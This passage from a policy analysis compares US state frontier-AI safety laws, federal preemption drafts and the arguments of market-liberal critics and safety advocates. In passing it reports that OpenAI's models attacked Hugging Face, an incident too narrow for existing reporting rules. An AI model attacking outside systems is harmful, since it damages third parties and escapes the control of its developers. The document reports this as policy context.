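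The prediction that disclosure would lead to heavier duties has been more accurate. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law ten months after SB 53. Its transparency duties are substantially identical to California's, according to Bullock, but it adds the outside audits that California and New York dropped.

The act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors must have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thinks the clause is well designed but doubts that Illinois can make it work. The AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write rules. He expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would then discourage a company from hiring a lax auditor.

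Market-liberal analysts seem to have published little about the final Illinois act, and nothing like their campaign against SB 1047. Frazier and Thierer did criticise a similar Illinois bill in 2025.

It is harder to show that disclosure caused the audits. Legislators had wanted audits since SB 1047, before any disclosure law existed, and the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had made politicians more worried about AI. But a disclosure law makes audits easier to add, because an auditor needs a written framework to check the company's conduct against. Once California had shown that companies would accept a duty to publish one, Illinois could build on that duty.

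Critics who feared that the laws were a first step were right about what some supporters wanted. Bullock wrote that the California, New York and Illinois laws "were always meant to lay the foundation for future efforts", and he expects growing risks to lead states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Both SB 53 and RAISE also require state agencies to report on whether the laws need updating. The Reason Foundation would be less troubled by this, since it wanted the reports to lead to better rules.

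State laws can also shrink. New York cut its release ban, and Colorado went further in May 2026 by replacing its 2024 act on AI discrimination with a law based mainly on giving notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Both states made these cuts before companies had to comply. SB 53 is the only frontier law that companies have had to follow so far, and every official proposal to change it in 2026 would have expanded it.

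### California's laws on outside verifiers

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Independent verification organisations are private bodies that check whether developers have dealt adequately with the risks of their systems. A law about verifiers need not require anyone to hire one, but it makes such a requirement easier to write later, because the state no longer has to set up a system of auditors at the same time.

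Market-liberal analysts disagreed about this approach. The Abundance Institute, where Chilson heads AI policy, registered opposition to SB 813, according to CalMatters. Ball favours licensed private verifiers and is affiliated with Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the model. No market-liberal analyst seems to have published a detailed position on AB 1405.

Someone wary of regulators might like that verifiers would compete, and that government would judge the verifiers instead of every AI model. Fiefia made a similar point about Utah, where legislators are looking for a way to require audits without expanding government. But the state would still have to decide who may be a verifier and when to revoke a licence, which would give it considerable influence over what verifiers look for. Bullock sees the opposite danger in Illinois, where the state has too little control to stop companies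 from choosing lenient auditors. Schruers raised the more basic difficulty that legislators have not yet defined what an AI audit should measure.

### The executive order against state laws

President Trump's December 2025 order was the main federal attempt to stop state AI laws from spreading. Besides ordering the Justice Department task force, Trump tried to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

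A leaked draft of the order cited SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version does not mention it. Phillips-Robins and Singer took this as a sign that the administration no longer regarded SB 53 and RAISE as its main targets. They also doubted the commission's legal authority to override state AI laws.

In June 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, reviewed the agencies' progress for the Washington Legal Foundation and found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, so the broadband threat had no target and the Federal Communications Commission was still waiting. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied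 that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

The order's clearest success came in Colorado. In April xAI sued to block the state's act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and a court then barred the state from enforcing the act. The legislature replaced it before any court ruled on the constitutional claims. The lawsuit put pressure on the state but set no precedent that would help challengers of SB 53 or RAISE.

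Jung wants a national standard but thought lawsuits could not create one, because each can challenge only one law and must show that it is unconstitutional. He thought preemption would need a bipartisan compromise in Congress. As of late November 2026, the administration had produced an order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Congress had not passed a preemption statute.

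### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had criticized preemption, but the announcement of Mythos helped persuade her to negotiate. The draft combined federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, much as Ball had proposed in a draft statute the previous October.

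Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a draft that would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents under rules close to SB 53's, including its revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check twice a year whether the developers complied with the act and whether their frameworks were adequate.

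| | Ball's draft (October 2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Companies that spent $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Outside audits | No duty | Twice a year, by a licensed verifier |
| Incident reports | On terms each company sets | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risks |
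| State laws barred | New rules for developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model |
| Length of the bar | Three years | Three years |
| Source | Ball | Mollenkamp |

The congressional draft would demand more of companies than Ball's. His statute would mainly require a company to say what it does, but the June draft would have an outsider judge whether that was enough and let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for the published documents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Here too, a draft modelled on SB 53 had gained heavier duties, this time before Congress had passed anything.

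In return, companies would get a bar on state law that better fits Ball's original complaint about SB 1047. Ball's own draft, read literally, would not have stopped a state from banning the release of a dangerous model. The June draft treated a developer's decision about whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of "development", so it would probably have blocked such a ban. But it preserved state laws on "post-deployment activities", and a state might have argued that a release ban fell under that exception.

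Bullock thought courts would reject that kind of argument. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law left to the federal government. By the same reasoning, he thought the draft would override any state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. His examples were Texas's ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material and, perhaps, state laws on chatbots for children.

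Bullock called the draft's federal rules the best framework yet proposed but judged the draft harmful overall because of its "sweeping" preemption. Chilson disagreed. In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, published in his newsletter Out of Control, he called the preemption "extremely narrow" and traced the dispute to a word missing from Bullock's account of the bargain. Trahan's office took a view closer to Chilson's and named only a few laws that the bill would override, including California's rule on publishing summaries of training data. Bullock's worry is plausible, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts would have no precedent to follow. But he also wrote that he would find a bill very reasonable if it replaced only the frontier safety laws, so he and Chilson differ more over what the draft's wording would do than over what the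 law should be.

Reactions to the audits did not follow the division over SB 1047. The Center for Data Innovation, whose analyst Omaar had preferred published frameworks to the audits in SB 1047, approved of licensed verifiers in a federal bill. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) wrote for the centre that the draft's core architecture "moves in the right direction". NetChoice, the technology lobby that had urged Hochul to veto RAISE, welcomed the federal standard, though its policy director criticised an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, written for the Lexington Institute, another think tank, Steidler (2026) called the draft arguably the most consequential action Congress had ever taken on AI.

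Most of the early opposition came from the other side. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Jung thought the sponsors had made real concessions but concluded that a patchwork "seems inevitable" because Congress was gridlocked.

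### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. They introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill keeps the frameworks, audits and incident reports, and would have companies report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's, and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

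This version is closer to Ball's ideas in one respect, because it bases coverage on a company's spending on AI research and development, a test Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended in 2025. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised that choice (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The word "new" also creates the same uncertainty about California's existing duties as in Ball's draft.

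Some former opponents now agreed. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". It also quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball had worked until that summer, saying that the bill "gets the AI regulatory balance right". Hammond argued that independent verifiers would let oversight adapt as quickly as the technology. The release leaves out critics, but it shows that a safety advocate and an analyst at a right-leaning think tank could support the same audits. Ball does not seem to have published a verdict on either bill. In an October 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, he had described his growing doubts about the political prospects of federal preemption.

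Fathom (2026) supported the bill because it sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the testing methods to competing verifiers. A critic such as Frazier could answer that "adequate" raises the same problem as "reasonable" did in RAISE as passed, though a specialist verifier would assess this before any judge did. Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses without waiting until a catastrophe was imminent.

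Meanwhile, the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not preempt state law. But it weakens the objection that no competent auditors exist, since the largest developers have promised to use one.

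### From a ceiling to a floor

The November elections changed what a federal law was likely to offer companies. Democrats won majorities in both houses, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Politico reported that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan's outline would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

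A federal floor undoes the exchange Ball had proposed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply. Companies would have to meet the federal requirements and any stricter state ones, including Illinois's audits if those turned out to be tougher than the federal audits. Thierer and Frazier had already rejected this arrangement for frontier models.

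By early December neither version had passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November he still spoke of passing the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. A bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

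At the December conference, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia, a Republican, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposed a three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

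## Where the critics and the safety advocates really part

Few of the market-liberal critics judged all four texts. The table lists their published verdicts, and a blank cell means the analyst or institute seems to have published none on that version. Neil Chilson's institute has no recorded position on SB 53, but Chilson criticised the bill in detail in Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, shortly before the final vote. Rinehart's colleague John Bailey reviewed the California, New York and Illinois laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

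| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Praised the drafting, gave no verdict | Preferred it to the White House's informal controls | Accepted; built his federal draft on it |
| Reason Foundation | "Heavy-handed" | Opposed | | Approved, with conditions |
| John Bailey | | | Mandated transparency is "the right starting point" | Same |
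| Hodan Omaar | Disliked the yearly audits | | | Approved most duties, opposed a state imposing them |
| Kevin Frazier | | Opposed | "More moderate", but a matter for Congress | Same |
| Adam Thierer | Opposed | Criticised an earlier draft, with Frazier | "More moderate", but a matter for Congress | Same |
| Neil Chilson | Opposed | | | Less onerous, but not worth its costs |
| Will Rinehart | "Probably illegal" | Opposed, judging the March draft | | |
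| Brian Chau and the Alliance for the Future | Opposed | Opposed | | |

Seven of the nine critics have taken a position on SB 53. Ball, the Reason Foundation and Bailey accept it. Omaar, Frazier and Thierer want Congress to set the rules instead, and Chilson rejects it. Rinehart and the Alliance for the Future attacked RAISE in 2025 but seem to have taken no position on the final laws. They may have accepted the laws or lost interest.

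### Four explanations of the split

The Reason Foundation offers the clearest comparison, because it condemned RAISE as passed and approved SB 53 within about six months. It also called SB 1047 heavy-handed in the article that praised SB 53. Its funders, the evidence about AI and the Congress in office were the same when it compared those two bills, so the difference in their texts is the best explanation for its opposing verdicts. The comparison with RAISE is less clear, because the foundation believed that the New York act required audits. But the clause it criticized most, which used the undefined term "unreasonable risk", really was in the text and has no equivalent in SB 53.

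The text doesn't fully explain the split, though, because people who read the same bill disagreed about it. Chilson shared Ball's view of SB 1047, calling its rules for developing models "vague and impossible to comply with", and he agreed that SB 53 was less onerous. But he then listed faults in SB 53, with remedies for most of them.

Chilson worried that if a stranger modified an open model, its original developer might have to publish a new report. He suggested adding a sentence to rule this out. A court would probably reach the same result without it, because the duty arises from the developer's own release. His complaint about whistleblowers is stronger. An employee could get a court order against a dismissal by showing "reasonable cause", and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. He feared that employees with weak claims could block ordinary layoffs, although the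 law protects only those who work on risk. He wanted to keep the protections but require a clearer link between the employee's report and the dismissal.

Chilson opposed the law because he thought the risks were small and the law would not reduce them much, so its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of any size. Ball thought the risks were large enough to justify a modest duty. Opposition shrank between 2024 and 2025 because the text changed, and differing estimates of the danger explain much of what remained.

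New evidence changed Ball's estimates, but it doesn't fully explain the split. He had already called transparency about safety plans a good idea on the Lawfare podcast soon after the veto, before most of the evidence he later cited had appeared. The evidence made him willing to go further, especially after Anthropic announced Mythos, when he proposed a temporary limit on releasing models that can find serious software flaws. Chilson's January 2026 review and Pethokoukis's article on Mythos show no similar change of view.

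On 1 July 2025 the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. That could explain why some people who had counted on the moratorium settled for a light state law, but it does not explain the position of Thierer and Frazier, who had also wanted the moratorium and went on asking Congress to displace the state laws after it failed. Companies did partly settle. Transformer reported that their complaints had moved from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and differing state rules, and that they mostly took these to Wiener's office rather than to the press. According to Project Liberty, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others that July to ask for their views, and most of the industry stayed neutral. Ball, whom Project Liberty calls a key figure in the moratorium effort, later accepted SB 53.

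On 9 July, eight days after the Senate vote, Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, but nothing public connects them to the vote. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the recommendations that Newsom's working group had published in June. In an episode of a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener said he had begun with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and had planned from the start to consider adding the group's proposals.

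The remaining possible explanation is that employers and funders determined analysts' positions. If so, colleagues should agree, and analysts should change their views when they change jobs. Ball has changed employers several times, according to a biography published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, but he already favoured transparency while at Mercatus, so his later jobs cannot have given him the idea. Rinehart and Bailey work for the same institute and sound quite different, although they were judging different texts sixteen months apart. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, while another R Street writer found most of California's new AI laws manageable. Employers may matter more in the argument about licensed private verifiers, which Fathom promotes, but the public record does not show whether Ball's belief in them or his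 affiliation with Fathom came first.

There is good evidence that opponents changed these laws, but no document seems to show a funder changing an analyst's verdict on them. A California Assembly committee recorded cuts to SB 53 as responses to opponents, including a narrower definition of a reportable incident. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the wider move in state bills from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The explanations therefore overlap, because political pressure helped produce the text that some critics then approved. That pressure also narrowed the reporting rule, which proved too narrow for the Hugging Face attack.

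### Salib's challenge to the critics

The sharpest criticism of this group came from Salib (2025), who shares its general distrust of AI regulation. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* addressed Ball, Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who had written with Ball in 2024 in favour of federal preemption. All three thought that AI might cause a large disaster and that some narrow law against it was justified, yet they opposed such a law when legislators produced one.

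Salib thought their criticisms, even if true, would apply to any law. Every statute contains some broad terms, every regulator is short of money, and any fixed fine hurts a small company more than a large one. A broad standard such as "reasonable" even has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because companies can improve their methods without waiting for legislators to amend a rule. He also thought SB 1047 and RAISE did well on the critics' own criteria, because both applied only to companies that spent heavily on training, barred private lawsuits and capped fines.

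Salib concluded that a critic should reject such a bill only if the critic can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to pass it. Suppose the bill will certainly pass if its critics stop opposing it, and a better law would be worth twice as much. Rejecting the bill then makes sense only if the better law has more than an even chance of passing. He considered most proposed AI legislation terrible, so he expected the alternative to be a worse law or none, and he advised critics to "take the W".

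The charge that the objections fit any law is partly right. Frazier's worry about overstretched attorneys general does apply to almost every statute. But a general objection can be much stronger against one law than another. The word "reasonable" causes far more trouble in a rule about whether a company may release its product than in a rule about good-faith mistakes in a published document. Salib described RAISE as requiring companies to publish a plan and to act reasonably about the risk of disaster. This omits the release ban, which several critics disliked most. He also repeated Frazier's mistake about audits.

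The critics can reasonably cite SB 53 in answer to his prediction. Newsom signed this narrower law exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, so the veto led neither to a law the critics thought worse nor to no law. New York followed the same path more quickly. But for people who valued SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, SB 53 is the worse law, and the same events confirm Salib's warning. Whether California gained by waiting depends on whether that duty was worth having, which is what the two camps disagreed about from the start.

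Salib has been right about Congress so far, since it had passed no frontier safety statute eighteen months after his article. He was less right to expect no federal action on AI safety, because in 2026 the administration restricted access to particular models without a new statute. Those restrictions fall well short of the uniform regime the critics had in mind.

Ball later conceded part of Salib's argument in practice. When a reader of Hyperdimensional asked him in 2024 what he would do instead of SB 1047, he mentioned technical standards developed with industry and scientists, and better cyber defences for key government services. By October 2025 he had written a complete bill, which meets Salib's demand that a critic describe the better law. He also said that SB 53 was worth doing, at least while Washington gave no lead, which is close to Salib's own case for taking an available law over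 a hypothetical better one. But he conceded nothing about SB 1047, which had a duty of care and a release ban that SB 53 lacked.

Rozenshtein also ended up in the middle, describing himself by October 2025 as somewhere between full preemption and none. He doubted that the Constitution already barred laws like California's, and he called SB 53's whistleblower clause and computing cluster "great". But he still thought that rules for developing frontier models affected all Americans alike, and asked Wiener, "isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" Anthropic (2025) had already answered much as Salib would. It endorsed SB 53 while preferring federal rules, arguing that developers would not wait for consensus in Washington before building powerful AI. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since the law would require its rivals to publish what it already published.

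### Why safety advocates want more than disclosure

Most safety advocates welcomed SB 53. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a detailed summary that its author posted on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls the law "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that later legislation will build on it. A commenter there worried that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to say less about catastrophe in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require them to discuss it. The author replied that the required reports would still have to cover the subject. Both may be right, in which case companies will discuss the danger mainly in documents their lawyers have checked.

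The fullest case that disclosure is not enough came from Americans for Responsible Innovation in November 2025. The group called SB 53 a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, and quoted Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". It said the law has no systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments, no standard for whether those commitments are good enough, no agency that can update the rules, and no special powers for officials in an emergency.

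Its most striking point is that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already on the market. This is nearly true, since the company would have to act only if it had promised to in its own framework.

The objection about updating applies mainly to a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise SB 53 when it likes, while Congress may take years to change a statute even when its members agree that it should. If a federal copy of SB 53 also barred stricter state laws, a definition as narrow as the one that excluded the Hugging Face attack could stay in force for a long time. The group therefore wanted an agency that could change which developers, incidents and parts of a framework the law covered. Thierer and the Reason Foundation would see that as giving officials open-ended power.

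Other writers made the same complaint about particular duties. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that the law doesn't require a company to report the details of a risk or act on it in time, which leaves individual employees to report a concrete danger from a released model before it does harm. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares the law with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, safety committees and quality checks, and concludes that SB 53 is not enough for a technology whose risks the state itself calls catastrophic. The comparison shows what regulators do when they can measure a danger, but it is less useful for AI, where inspectors would have few agreed measurements to take.

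RAISE's Assembly sponsor, Bores, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that publication is not enough even when companies are honest. He imagines one company that tests a model for six months and another that tests for three and reaches the market first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. A published safety plan would make this visible but give neither company a reason to stop, whereas a legal minimum would bind both.

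He cites cybersecurity as a precedent. New York required financial institutions to run security programmes from 2017 and extended data security duties to other businesses in 2019, and Wall Street did not move away. This is fair evidence that an industry can operate under minimum standards, but it does not establish that a state can write them for AI, because banks and their regulators had far more experience of data breaches than anyone has of AI catastrophes. There is some support for the race he describes. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had weakened their promises to pause, as one would expect if each feared falling behind.

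Wiener put more trust in publicity. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that SB 1047 had been a liability law, which "didn't fly", and that SB 53 was a transparency law. He said a company without a safety policy may say so and face the "blowback". The Assembly committee read the text more strictly, but the practical difference is small because there is no minimum standard. In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had said the opposite three months earlier, so safety advocates also disagree among themselves about how much disclosure can achieve.

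### Shared measures and disputed ones

The critics who accept a special law for frontier developers agree with the safety advocates on more than the arguments over SB 1047 suggest. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and the two groups agree on a little more than that.

| Measure | Critics who accept a disclosure law | Safety advocates | In state law by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
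| Published safety framework | Accept | Accept | California, New York, Illinois |
| Incident reports to government | Accept; Ball's draft let companies set the terms | Accept; many want a wider definition | California, New York, Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | Accept; Ball's draft left it out | Accept | California, Illinois |
| Statutory duty to act reasonably | Mostly reject | Want it | None; New York repealed its version |
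| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | Divided | Want it | None of the first two laws; Illinois requires yearly audits |
| Power to stop a release | Mostly reject; Ball accepted a narrow, temporary limit | Want it for extreme risks | None |

The two sides disagree less sharply over a statutory duty to act reasonably than the table suggests, because the common law already imposes one. Ball wants courts to apply it after an injury, while Americans for Responsible Innovation and Bores want the state to be able to apply it before one. The choice depends on whether the threat of a lawsuit would deter a company, and in May 2026 Ball himself wrote that liability law handles catastrophic risk poorly. His objection to applying the duty in advance therefore depends more on his other argument, that nobody can say beforehand what the duty requires.

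Views on audits no longer separate the critics from the safety advocates. Critics object to officials deciding whether a company's precautions are good enough, and using a private verifier gives that decision to someone else. Even so, Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation supported the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Some advocates thought even twice-yearly audits were too weak, and Mollenkamp reported that one safety group said the June 2026 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) suggested that the FRONTIER Act might not fully satisfy either side. The market-liberal analysts who dislike audits have said little about these federal ones.

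The two sides still disagree most clearly about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Advocates want officials to be able to act when they learn a catastrophe is about to happen, and RAISE as passed would have let a court do so. Most critics think the same power would be used against models that are merely new. Ball's proposal after Mythos falls between these positions. The White House's improvised restrictions led both him and the advocates to see the lack of legal limits on such a power as a problem.

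Frazier pressed Wiener on who should decide, noting that California objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws to people outside their borders, yet Wiener's supporters hoped SB 53 would change how AI companies behave nationwide. Wiener answered that imprisoning someone for helping with an abortion is very different from regulating companies that do business in California. His reply relies partly on judging one law good and the other bad, which Frazier's question was meant to exclude. His point about doing business in the state is stronger, especially for a duty to publish. Wiener agreed that fifty different sets of rules would be undesirable. He would accept a strong federal law, but not a "watered-down" one that also barred the states from acting.

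Whether critics can safely accept a disclosure law depends partly on whether stricter rules will follow. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that outside audits could return under California's next governor. Chilson told small developers to expect their exemption to narrow or vanish. Albergotti had asked how far lawmakers could go before the technology industry began to leave. These critics see even a modest duty as dangerous because it makes further laws easier to pass. The Reason Foundation worries more that a disclosure law will be run badly.

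Unlike Ball's draft, the June 2026 congressional draft set an end date for its transparency and audit duties as well as for its limits on state law. Both would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The end date reassures critics who fear ever-growing regulation and gives advocates a set time to ask for more.
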